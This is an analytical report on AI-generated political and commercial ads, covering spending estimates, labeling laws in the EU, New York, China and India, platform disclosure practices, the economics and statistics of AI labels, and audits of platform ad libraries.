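For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer (about a quarter of the ads in the October count had one), and looked for AI visuals in the ads they already monitored. They took the spending estimate for each ad from AdImpact, a commercial tracking firm. The total covers what sponsors paid to run the ads on broadcast television, streaming television and online. It includes an ad whether AI made the whole video or a single shot.

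So the $187 million measures how widely campaigns showed AI ads, but is little help in estimating how many they made. The October total came from only 220 videos, at an average of about $620,000 each. Most of these were not the cheap ads, made in many variations, that could overwhelm an archive. The project's method would probably miss most ads of that kind, because obscure online ads seldom make the news.

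The project calls its figures an undercount. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) mentions a survey in which 83% of political professionals said they use AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that use, such as drafting a script, is not visible in the finished ad. The project may also have looked harder for AI ads in 2026 than in 2024, which would exaggerate the growth.

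Total ad spending grew much less, rising 8% from 2024, according to AdImpact data reported in Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026). AI-made ads accounted for about 1.6% of the 2025–26 total given in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). Campaigns appear to have moved money from ordinary ads to AI-made ones more than they bought extra advertising.

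### From one brief to many ads

The number of ad variants (versions of the same ad that differ in words, image, voice or audience) could grow much faster than ad spending. An advertiser gives a platform's tool a short brief, typically a web address, a few pictures, a goal and a budget. The tool writes headlines, generates or extends images, and adapts them to each screen format. The platform's software then shows viewers different combinations and moves the budget toward the combinations that get the most clicks or sales.

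The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of options for each element. Ten headlines, six images, four voices and five audiences make 1,200 ad variants. Adding five more headlines, which costs the advertiser almost nothing, brings the total to 1,800.

Advertisers seem to use only a small part of this capacity. Meta told investors in October 2024 that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month, or about 15 each. The total counts ads created, whether or not anyone saw them, and some of the tools only reword text or extend an image's background. The average could be much higher now.

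The need to test ads limits how many versions are useful. An advertiser needs around 43,000 views of each version to reliably tell a 1% click rate from a 1.2% one, so the airport's 900,000 appearances would be enough to compare about 20 complete ads. Software can get around this limit by estimating which headline works across all the ads that contain it, so an advertiser has less reason to keep the number of versions small.

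### Where growth is tenfold and where it is not

Claims that AI increases content by "orders of magnitude" are true of some AI-made content and false of the measured totals.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI tracks delivered to Deezer daily | 10,000 (January 2025) | 90,000 (October 2026) | 9 times |
| All tracks delivered to Deezer daily | 100,000 | 180,000 | 1.8 times |
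| AI share of streams on Deezer | 0.5% (September 2025) | 1–3% (October 2026) | 2 to 6 times |
| Share of web pages with AI text | about 11% (January 2025) | 24% (August 2026) | about 2 times |
| Spending on AI-made US political ads | under $50,000 (2024) | $187 million (2026) | over 3,000 times |
| All US political ad spending | about $11.2 billion (2024) | $12.06 billion (2026) | 1.08 times |

The largest multiple starts from almost zero, so it is a poor guide to future growth. The music series is more informative because it began at a tenth of deliveries and still grew ninefold in 21 months. Tenfold growth within a few years is realistic for a duty that covers only AI content, while the measured increases for a duty that covers all content are below twofold. A hundredfold increase is best treated as a stress test. It is most likely with ad variants, because advertisers can produce more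 versions without spending more.

### If nobody sees it, does it matter?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, dispute that more AI content means more harm to elections. They argue that AI misinformation matters only if AI produces more falsehood than reliable information, the falsehoods reach people, and those people are persuaded. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. People have limited time, most get their news from a few sources they trust, and any new item competes with everything else, including entertainment. More supply raises consumption only where people want something they cannot already get. Anyone who wants false stories about an election can already find plenty, and those who consume the most tend to seek them out.

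Simon and Altay also doubt that exposure influences people much. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect on their behavior.

The music figures support the argument about attention, at least on a service that does not recommend AI tracks. Simon and Altay also rely on the 2024 elections, which are weaker evidence because campaigns in the United States had barely begun to use AI-made ads. Those elections could not show what happens when campaigns spend $187 million on such ads. Advertisers also pay platforms to put ads in front of people, so they do not need people to seek the ads out. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates. A local vote on a runway might well be such a case.

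The duty to keep a record applies however few people see the content, even though limited attention protects audiences from sheer quantity. Article 39 requires a repository entry for an ad whether ten people scrolled past it or a million watched it. A platform that removes a post nobody has read still owes the author a statement of reasons, unless the post falls under the exception for spam.

Because attention is limited, each ad also gets fewer viewers as the number of ads grows. If the airport's 900,000 appearances are divided among nine ads, each ad appears 100,000 times, and someone will probably notice a false claim and complain. If they are divided among 9,000 ads, each appears only 100 times. The audience sees the same amount of advertising, but the repository holds a thousand times as many entries, and hardly anyone has seen the ad that a reporter would need to find.

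## Labels on AI-made content

An AI label is a visible notice that AI made or altered the item it accompanies. Viewers don't have to search for it, as they would for an entry in an ad library, and can read it in about a second. But a platform can't label an item until it finds out that the item is AI-made. When the platform fails to find out, viewers see an ordinary-looking, unlabeled item, and how much that misleads them depends on how common AI-made content has become.

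### From the tool to the screen

Suppose one of the ads against the runway shows a tearful woman outside her house as a jet skims the roof, and an AI video tool generated the whole scene. The platform can find this out in three ways. The tool may have added a machine-readable mark, the advertiser may declare at upload that it used AI, or the platform's detection software may flag the video as probably AI-generated. The platform then decides whether to show a label, how to word it and where to put it.

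Toolmakers can mark AI-made content with watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, or with metadata. The best-known metadata standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records what kind of source produced the file. A platform that finds a mark can be fairly sure that AI played some part. But a tool adds marks only if its maker built them in, and a platform finds only the marks it has software to read. Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID, but that list leaves out many other toolmakers and the models people run on their own computers. Marks can also be lost or deliberately removed before a file reaches its audience.

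Declarations can cover content from any tool, but they depend on what advertisers know and are willing to admit. A client may not know which pictures its agency generated with AI. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, cites an Austrian trade guide, according to which the agency rather than the client usually carries the labeling duty under EU law. Rijo also reports that two of Google's interfaces for ad buyers store the advertiser's answer in a field that cannot be cleared once set. That could help enforcement, because a regulator can punish a false "no" more easily than a missing answer.

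Detection software works without help from the toolmaker or the advertiser, but it flags some genuine items and misses some AI-made ones. If a platform receives 100 million genuine items a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the platform will label a million of them as AI-made every day. The platform can require stronger evidence before it labels anything, but then it will miss more AI-made items.

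Marks can also produce unwanted labels. In May 2024 Meta began to show a "Made with AI" label. Photographers complained when it appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched with AI tools, and Meta renamed the label "AI info" that July. The new wording was harder to call false, but it gave viewers less information about what AI had done to the picture.

The three methods could make up for each other's gaps if they missed different items. If marks caught 30% of AI-made items, declarations 20% and detectors 40%, all independently, only about a third (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) would escape all three. In practice the gaps probably overlap, and labels work best on content whose makers had nothing to hide. An advertiser who wants to pass off an invented resident as a real one, for example, will not declare it and has no reason to prefer a tool that marks its output.

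### The duties in force

The EU's AI Act divides labeling duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) mentions an exception for standard editing, such as correcting spelling. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots,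 AI-Generated Text*, the draft of those guidelines applied the deepfake rule even to advertisers who did not intend to deceive anyone.

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. A European Union regulation signed that July gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this grace period has ended and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, the marking duty has covered older systems for only a few days, too short a time to measure its effect.

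The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how companies can comply. One part covers marking and detection for providers, and another covers labels for deployers, with an optional EU icon in three variants. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code generally asks providers for several layers of marking, so that one can survive if another fails. The Commission promises signatories "legal certainty", but according to the July regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies.

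New York has a much narrower rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers ads for property or services that contain a "synthetic performer", meaning a computer-generated figure who appears to be a human performer but is not recognizable as any real one. Whoever produces or creates the ad must conspicuously disclose in it that it contains a synthetic performer, if they actually know that it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The act exempts audio ads, ads in which AI only translates a human performer's words, and ads for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer is used the same way in the work itself. It places no duty on the newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that carry the ads. The law firm Croke Fairchild, in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*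 (2026), stresses that the duty arises from the performer's presence, whether or not the ad misleads anyone.

China gives AI providers, users and platforms separate labeling duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require providers to add both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and to ensure that downloaded copies keep the visible label. People who post AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labeling function, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, platforms label an item as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if they have only a user's statement,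 and as suspected if they have only other evidence.

That grading sensibly addresses the weaknesses of each method, since viewers can tell a confirmed mark from a guess. But the Chinese rules contain a large exception. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* reports that a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it. The provider must first explain the user's labeling duties in an agreement, and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Whether the content then gets a visible label depends on the user's honesty, unless the platform finds the metadata or other evidence.

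India's amended internet rules apply to audio, images and video, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* reports that platforms offering tools to create or share synthetic content must give it a prominent visible label and, where technically possible, permanent metadata. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that platforms must also look for unlabeled synthetic content themselves. Platforms had ten days to prepare between the announcement and the start date.

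| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | Content covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50(2) | August 2, 2026 (older systems: December 2) | Providers of AI systems | Audio, images, video and text |
| EU, Article 50(4) | August 2, 2026 | Deployers | Deepfakes, and unreviewed text on public matters |
| New York | June 9, 2026 | Whoever produces or creates the ad | Commercial ads with synthetic human performers |
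| China | September 1, 2025 | Providers, platforms and people who post | AI-made content generally |
| India | February 20, 2026 | Platforms | Audio, images and video |

These rules apply unevenly to the runway ad. If the video shows a real street in the city, the EU would probably treat it as a deepfake, because it resembles an existing place and could pass as authentic. A video of an invented woman against a plain background is less certain to count, because the EU definition refers to existing people. An AI-written paragraph about aircraft noise needs no label in the EU if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. New York's law would probably not apply to the ad, because the rival airport is trying to influence a vote, not sell flights.

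### Notices behind a menu

Google and Meta both changed how they disclose AI use in ads in July 2026, shortly before Article 50 took effect. *Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) describes Google's new "How this ad was made" section for ads on Google Search, YouTube and Discover. Viewers open it from the three-dot menu or information icon on an ad. Google fills in the section automatically when advertisers use its AI ad tools. Advertisers who make an ad elsewhere can use a control to indicate that they used AI. A label may also appear on the ad itself, depending on local law.

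Google leaves advertisers to judge whether their ads comply with AI labeling laws. Its *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) names the EU, India and New York as places with such laws and warns that using Google's label setting does not guarantee compliance. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* requires election advertisers to tick a separate checkbox if synthetic or altered content is consequential to the ad's claims and, for some formats, to put a prominent notice in the ad as well.

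Meta also puts its notice behind a three-dot menu, under "About this ad" on Facebook and Instagram (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads*). Meta adds the notice automatically to ads made with some of its own AI tools and some outside tools, such as Photoshop and Dall-E.

Google's help page calls its menu notices "post-click" disclosures, and their weakness is that viewers must click to see them. Only one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreements that Bakos and colleagues studied. If viewers open an ad's menu once in every thousand appearances, the runway campaign's 900,000 appearances will lead someone to the notice 900 times. The real rate could be higher, since a menu takes less effort than a contract, or lower, since few people expect to find anything useful there. Either way, a notice behind a menu is more useful to a reporter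 checking one suspicious ad than to the homeowners scrolling past it.

Automatic disclosure also gives advertisers a reason to avoid the platforms' own tools. Google adds a notice to ads made with its generator, but an advertiser who makes the same picture with a tool that doesn't mark its output can leave the disclosure setting off.

### Counting the labels

In its October 2026 count of 220 political videos, the Wesleyan Media Project found that more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, Rogelberg reported in Fortune. The undisclosed share of all AI-made political ads was probably higher, because the project found some of the videos through their AI disclaimers. Leaving out a disclosure does not necessarily break a rule, however. New York's law, for example, covers only commercial ads.

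Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made media, found much less disclosure in commercial ads. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company searched Meta's ad library for the names of 509 companies, including Lufthansa and Temu, and ran 37,768 image and video files through its own detector. The detector flagged 3,379 files, or about 9%, and only two of those came with ad copy that mentioned AI.

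The searches also returned ads from retailers, affiliates and scam pages that used a company's name, so Resemble sorted the files by who had run the ad. Staff then labeled 3,216 of the flagged files by content and style. About 70% looked like real photographs or footage, and 46% showed a person. None of the 971 files that Resemble checked for provenance metadata had any, so a researcher could not have used it to find AI-made ads in that sample. The toolmakers may never have added the metadata, or it may have been lost before the files reached the library.

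Resemble calls its rates a floor because it did not check the sound in most of the videos. In a smaller set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, it identified 62 of 142 fakes by sound alone. But the rates are a floor only if wrongly flagged files do not outnumber missed ones. If the detector caught 90% of AI-made files and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, about 1,800 of the 3,379 flagged files would be genuine and need no AI disclosure. That would halve the estimate of how many ads contain AI. It would barely change the finding that advertisers almost never disclosed AI use, since only two of the remaining 1,600 or so files would have disclosures.

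The study is good evidence that advertisers rarely mention AI in the text of their ads, but it provides little evidence about how well they obey labeling laws. Resemble could not determine where most of the ads had run, so it is unclear how many fell under the EU's or New York's rules. At most 46% of the files could have contained a synthetic performer, because the rest did not show a person. The count also covers only the ad copy, so it would have missed a notice under "About this ad."

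Neither count tests the platforms' own labeling. To test it, researchers could upload files they had made themselves, some with AI and some without, and record which ones the platform labeled. They would know the origin of every file, so they would not need a detector. If they used several AI tools and declared only half of the AI-made files, they could also see which signals the platform uses. The files made without AI would show how often it labels people's work by mistake.

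### What a label costs the advertiser

Advertisers have a good reason not to disclose that an ad is AI-made. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarizes experiments by Anindya Ghose, Hyesoo Lee and two colleagues at Emory University, who compared ads made by human experts, human ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. The fully AI-made ads drew up to 19% more clicks than the human ones, while the modified ads did no better. When the researchers told people that an ad was AI-made, clicks fell by 31.5%.

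Together, these figures give advertisers a strong incentive to use AI and hide it. Suppose a human-made ad gets 1,000 clicks. An AI-made ad that achieves the full 19% gain gets 1,190, but if a label cuts that by 31.5%, it gets about 815, fewer than the human-made ad. If every AI-made ad had to carry a prominent label, many advertisers might go back to human-made ads, except where AI saved them enough money to make up for the lost clicks.

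New York's penalties are small by comparison. A commercial ad that appears 900,000 times with a click rate of 1% gets 9,000 clicks, and a label would reduce that by about 2,800. If each click is worth a dollar to the advertiser, omitting the label is worth $2,800, more than the $1,000 penalty for a first violation. Later violations carry a $5,000 penalty, but omitting the label is still profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below about 57%. The statute leaves open whether each variant of an ad is a separate violation. If a court decided that it was, an advertiser with 400 unlabeled variants would owe almost $2 million.

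The 31.5% drop does not show what people believed about the ads. Viewers may have doubted the product, disliked the use of AI, or lost interest. The label's effect also depends on whether an ad used AI, not whether it is honest, so an honest sofa ad with a disclosed AI-generated living room loses clicks that a dishonest ad with human actors would keep. If viewers avoid labeled ads because they can easily choose unlabeled ones, the effect could shrink once nearly every ad carries a label. To measure belief, an experiment would have to show people true and false claims, with and without labels, and check whether the label helped them tell the two apart or made them doubt both equally.

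Rijo (2026), in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising trade body, cited the NYU figure in August 2026 to argue against labeling every use of AI. The IAB's voluntary framework asks for a label only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic, factual or human-made. Under it, a retailer should label AI-generated pictures of furniture if it photographed neither the furniture nor the room. A supplement company doesn't need to label a real photograph of its product set in an AI-generated kitchen, and advertising text generally needs no label.

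A narrower rule of this kind would require fewer labels and tie them more closely to deception. But advertisers would have to decide whether their own ads might mislead, when labeling them could reduce clicks by almost a third. New York's test leaves less room for judgment because it depends only on whether the ad contains a synthetic performer.

### What a missing label means

Many viewers will probably treat an unlabeled item as genuine. Suppose that half of 1,000 items are AI-made, that 30% of those are labeled, and that no genuine item is. That leaves 350 AI-made items and 500 genuine ones without a label, so these viewers would be wrong about 350 of the 850 unlabeled items, or 41%.

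In general, let *p* be the share of content that is AI-made and *r* the recall of the labels. The unlabeled AI-made items are a share *p*(1 − *r*) of everything, and all unlabeled items are a share 1 − *pr*. So the chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

A recall of 30% is slightly better than the disclosure rate in the Wesleyan count. The table compares it with two higher rates.

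| AI-made share of content | Labels catch 30% | Labels catch 80% | Labels catch 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 24% | 18% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 8% |

The 24% row matches Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages, and the 50% row is close to the AI share of new tracks on Deezer. If Deezer's detector catches 99.9% of AI tracks, about one in a thousand unflagged tracks would be AI-made, but if it catches 80%, one in six would be.

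Labels with low recall do little for viewers at any level of AI use. At 30% recall, a missing label lowers the chance that an item is AI-made from 10% to 7%, or from 90% to 86%. It always multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 1 − *r*, where *r* is recall, or 0.7 in this case. If half of all content were AI-made, a viewer who remembered this and doubted everything equally would be better off than one who trusted every unlabeled item.

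As AI content becomes more common, labels must catch a larger share of it for a missing label to remain equally good evidence that a person made the item. Suppose lawmakers want no more than 5% of unlabeled items to be AI-made. Labels must then catch 53% of AI-made items when a tenth of content is AI-made, 95% when half is, and 99.4% when nine tenths is. A labeling system that works acceptably today could therefore fail within a few years, even if it still catches the same share of AI-made items.

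Low recall also helps advertisers who don't disclose AI use. If nearly every AI-made ad carried a label, few unlabeled ads would be AI-made, and viewers could trust them. When most AI-made ads have no label, an advertiser who hides AI use looks like everyone else, while an honest competitor loses clicks. More advertisers then have reason to stop disclosing, which lowers recall further. Laws that require toolmakers to mark AI-made content are promising because the marks don't depend on advertisers' willingness to disclose.

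The formula treats all AI-made content alike, so its result is probably too optimistic for the items that matter most. If 30% of AI-made items carry labels but only 5% of those meant to deceive do, a missing label does almost nothing to rule out a deliberate fake.

### When most items carry a label

Even near-perfect labels become less informative as AI-made content becomes more common. Suppose labels catch 95% of AI-made items and wrongly appear on 1% of genuine ones. If a tenth of content is AI-made, someone who scrolls past 200 posts sees about 21 labels, and each raises the chance that a post is AI-made from 10% to 91%. If nine tenths is AI-made, the same person sees about 171 labels, and each raises the chance from 90% to 99.9%. Each label is more likely to be correct in the second case, but viewers learn little from it because they could already have assumed the post was AI-made.

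This is a clear case of accumulation, because people have no reason to look at even such a short notice. Google has warned EU regulators that people will find it harder to get clear context if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood online content. Google sells ads and AI tools, so it has an interest in fewer labels, but the number of labels people would see supports its warning. Companies that label everything to be safe would cause this problem sooner.

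Some labels would remain useful even if most content carried one. Viewers could still learn something from a notice that AI had made up a real politician's statement, because most AI-made content does not do that. But the label would have to describe what AI did. "AI info" is too broad because it covers everything from a retouched sky to an invented speech.

Another approach is to mark the exceptions, the content that is not AI-made. When nine tenths of content is AI-made and labels catch 95% of it, a missing label lowers the chance that a post is AI-made from 90% to 31%, a much bigger change than a label makes. Cameras could give viewers this information directly by recording in a file's metadata that they took the picture. Photographers and news organizations would want to keep such a mark, whereas advertisers want to avoid an AI label. But dishonest advertisers would then have a reason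 to fake the mark, and people would suspect genuine pictures without it. The residents under the flight path, for example, might not be believed if they filmed a real jet on an old phone.

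## Ad libraries and what audits of them found

An ad library lets people look up ads they never saw, but only if they can find the right entry and the entry is accurate. Audits since 2018 have found problems with both, most of which had little to do with the number of ads.

### What a library contains

The first large ad libraries were voluntary. Facebook began archiving American political ads in May 2018, after Russia had used online ads to interfere in the 2016 election. It promised to keep them for seven years, while other ads stayed visible only as long as they ran. Advertisers had to declare which of their ads were political. Facebook also looked for undeclared political ads. If it found one already running, it stopped the ad and archived it with the payer's name blank.

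Article 39 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to record every ad they show, so they don't have to decide which ads belong in the library. The table shows how the required fields apply to the runway ad.

| Required field | Entry for the runway ad |
| --- | --- |
| The ad's content, including the product or brand and the subject | The video of the jet, with the runway as its subject |
| On whose behalf it ran | The residents' group |
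| Who paid, if someone else did | The rival airport |
| When it ran | The three weeks before the vote |
| Whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people | Homeowners over fifty |
| How many people it reached, with a breakdown by EU country for targeted groups | 60,000, all in one country |

The library must also include posts that users, such as influencers, have declared to be commercial. Article 39 does not require the library to state an ad's price or mention AI. It exempts some details of ads that a platform removed because they were illegal or broke its terms.

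People can search an ad library in up to three ways. A reporter checking one suspicious ad can type the advertiser's name into a web page and look through the results. A researcher studying thousands of ads can use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request records as data it can sort and count. Some companies also offer files to download.

In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (2020), Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy found that the library's API allowed searches only by keyword or by the ID of an advertiser's page. To collect the whole archive, they downloaded Facebook's list of pages with political ads every week and requested each page's ads. The API returned each ad's text, dates and approximate spending, but no images or videos.

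### Missing and misspelled payers

Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy collected 3.7 million ads that ran between May 2018 and June 2019. They found that 54.6% of the pages with political ads never named a payer. Most of these pages were small, and together they accounted for only 5.4% of the ads and 2.4% of the spending. Other pages named a payer for only some of their ads. In total, 357,099 ads ran without a payer's name, at a cost of at least $37 million.

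Some advertisers typed their names with small differences in spelling, which made one payer look like several. This affected about 300,000 ads, worth $61 million. Anyone who searched for a single spelling would have underestimated what those advertisers spent. Edelson and colleagues recommended identifying advertisers by official registration numbers instead of typed names, as Google already did.

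The auditors could not check whether a plausible name given for an ad's payer was true, and Facebook made little effort to check. A Vice reporter bought ads that falsely named US Senate candidates as the payers.

After the researchers reported gaps in the archive, Facebook restored 46,210 ads that it had excluded by mistake. Another 7,817 ads were no longer available, which the researchers could detect only because they had kept their own copies. In a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had removed, 79% did not seem to belong in a political archive, but some of the others came from candidates for office.

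### Ads that Facebook failed to recognize

Researchers cannot tell from a political ad archive alone how many political ads are missing from it. To find out, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues copied running ads of every kind before they could disappear, for *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022). From July 2020 to February 2021, their software visited 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad, aiming to visit each one every 24 hours. It collected 33.8 million ads, of which 4.2 million were classed as political in Facebook's ad library.

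They then examined the undeclared ads, which Facebook had to classify without the advertiser's help.

| | Facebook flagged it as political | Facebook did not flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Not counted |

Facebook was therefore right about 45% of the ads it flagged (its precision) and caught 22% of undeclared political ads (its recall).

Both figures are partly estimates. The researchers labeled a sample of flagged American ads by hand, found that 55% were not political, and applied that rate to flagged ads worldwide. They counted missed ads only on clearly political pages, such as those of candidates, because Facebook required these pages to declare every ad they ran. They also left out ads that Facebook blocked before they ran. Including those ads would have raised Facebook's recall.

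Despite the low recall, the library included most political ads, because most advertisers declared theirs. The 116,963 missed ads were less than 3% of all the political ads in the study. That small share still matters, because an advertiser could avoid the archive just by leaving a box unticked. A missed ad disappeared from the library once it stopped running. Under Article 39, it would now stay for a year in the EU, though nothing would identify it as political.

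Le Pochat and colleagues also found large differences between countries. On clearly political pages, Facebook missed 0.85% of ads in the United States and up to 45% elsewhere. Volume is a poor explanation, because the United States had produced millions of political ads in a single year. The researchers blamed, among other things, Facebook's failure to adapt adequately to local conditions. They found that the worst offenders could keep buying ads after repeated violations, even while Facebook had temporarily banned all political ads in the United States.

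### Looking for known ads

A more direct way to test a library is to collect ads from people's screens and then look for them in the library. The Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst did this for the services of 11 companies in December 2023 and January 2024. *Full Disclosure: Stress Testing Tech Platforms' Ad Repositories* (Mozilla and CheckFirst, 2024) describes a plan to capture 100 ads on each platform and search for them a day later.

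Auditors found all of the YouTube ads in the platforms' ad libraries, 99 of 100 from AliExpress, and 67% of those from Google Search. The missing Google ads may have been in the library. Google took up to 72 hours to add some ads, and it assembles many search ads from interchangeable headlines and images, so the archived version could differ slightly from the one the auditors saw.

On AliExpress, 65% of the entries had no targeting criteria or lacked them for individual countries. The site also blocked the testers at one point because its software flagged their fast scrolling as bot activity. Google's library went back to 2018 but still had no keyword search, so a reporter could look up an advertiser or a web domain but could not type "runway" and see who was advertising about it.

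Mozilla and CheckFirst concluded that none of the libraries was fully functional, but they saw progress, since Google and Facebook had published no targeting criteria when Mozilla examined them in 2019. Their test could not show whether an ad would still be in the library months later, which matters more to a researcher who starts work after an election.

### Two disclosures about the same ad

The DSA requires platforms to explain an ad's targeting to the viewer under Article 26 and in the ad library under Article 39. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations using data from Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the ads its volunteers see and the accompanying "Why am I seeing this ad?" text.

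The study covers 48,511 explanations from users in Germany. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook and went back to 2017, so the researchers could trace how its explanations changed. To compare platforms, they drew 3,500 ads each from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, all shown between September 2024 and March 2025. They checked fewer ads against the libraries because many records lacked a usable identifier.

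Nearly all the explanations on Facebook and Instagram gave specific details, such as an age range or a country, as did about three quarters of those on X. On YouTube, 98.9% were generic phrases such as "Your activity."

YouTube's ad explanations could also leave out a relevant fact. The researchers set up four new profiles with different privacy settings and ran 60 searches, such as "Rent a car," from each. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. For the profile with personalization and search history switched on, the explanations of these ads listed search terms as a factor. For the other three, they listed only "time of day and general location," although the searches were the same.

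Next, the researchers looked for the ads in the libraries.

| Platform | Ads checked | Ads matched to an entry | Share matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 351 | 181 | 52% |
| Instagram | 438 | 399 | 91% |
| X | 2,190 | 1,458 | 67% |
| YouTube | 3,500 | 189 | 5% |

Benzaamia and colleagues found the clearest evidence of missing entries for Facebook and Instagram, because they could search for each ad by its own number. They could not find 48% of the Facebook ads or 9% of the Instagram ads. All the ads were less than a year old, so they should still have been in the library. The researchers could not determine whether Meta had never added the entries or had removed them too early.

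The paper's 6% figure for YouTube has a different meaning because Google provides no number that connects the ad on a viewer's screen with its entry in the library. The researchers had to search advertisers' pages for thumbnails of the same video, and only 189 of the 806 possible matches they found were unambiguous. Many of the other ads were probably in the library, as Mozilla and CheckFirst's perfect score for YouTube suggests. But without a number linking an ad to its entry, an outsider cannot check whether the entry is accurate.

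Even the matched entries left out much of what viewers had been told. The table shows how often the library omitted a reason given to the viewer.

| Reason given to the viewer | Meta | Google | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Age, gender and similar traits | 0% | No data | 0.4% |
| Interests or past behavior | 100% | 42% | 68% |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | 100% | No data | 68% |
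| The advertiser's own customer list | 100% | 0% (one ad) | 93% |
| Resemblance to existing customers or followers | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Meta's library has gaps because its only targeting fields are age, gender and location. The entry for the runway ad would show that the sponsor had targeted people over fifty in the city, but not that it had targeted homeowners. The data Meta did publish was reliable, and the age and gender data matched in every case.

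Google's library lists broad categories, such as "Demographic info," but not the ages or genders the advertiser chose. X publishes many specific terms but does not label them, so a reader cannot tell whether "computer games" is an interest, a topic or a keyword. Some of X's terms also differ from what viewers saw. In one case, X told a viewer that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in data centers, while the library listed laptop and desktop computers.

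Overall, 46.5% of the reasons shown to viewers were missing from Google's library, 28.9% from X's, and 28% from Meta's. Google's figure is the highest mainly because its library has no field for the time of day, which matters little to most investigations. Without that category, Google's share falls to 24%.

### A test campaign on YouTube

The entries can also name the wrong party as responsible for the targeting. Benzaamia and colleagues tested this by buying their own YouTube campaign. Google required a location, so they chose France. They left every other targeting option open and switched on the settings that let Google's software find a suitable audience.

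Google's library listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as criteria the advertiser had chosen for the campaign, although the researchers had chosen only location. Google's software may have added the other two to improve results, in which case the library listed the platform's decision as the advertiser's. If the software did not use them, the entry was false.

One campaign cannot show how often this error occurs, but it matters because advertisers increasingly let the platform choose the audience. If the platform's software selected a mostly male audience for a job ad, for example, a regulator reading such an entry would investigate the employer. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on X, but after several months X had not approved them as advertisers.

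### Searching by hand for AI-made ads

A team at New York University wanted to find out from the ad libraries which political ads used AI. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working*, Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) describe their attempt to build an archive of AI use in political communication around the 2024 US election. They asked political consultants and the public for examples, but consultants sent very few, perhaps because voters dislike the technology.

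Google and Meta already required some political advertisers to disclose AI use, and both showed viewers a label. So research assistants searched the companies' ad libraries by hand for a small gray line that read "digitally created." They also exported the ads but couldn't filter them for AI use, because the exported data had no field for it. The final archive held 71 examples from all sources, including some that were not ads, such as a fake robocall in President Biden's voice.

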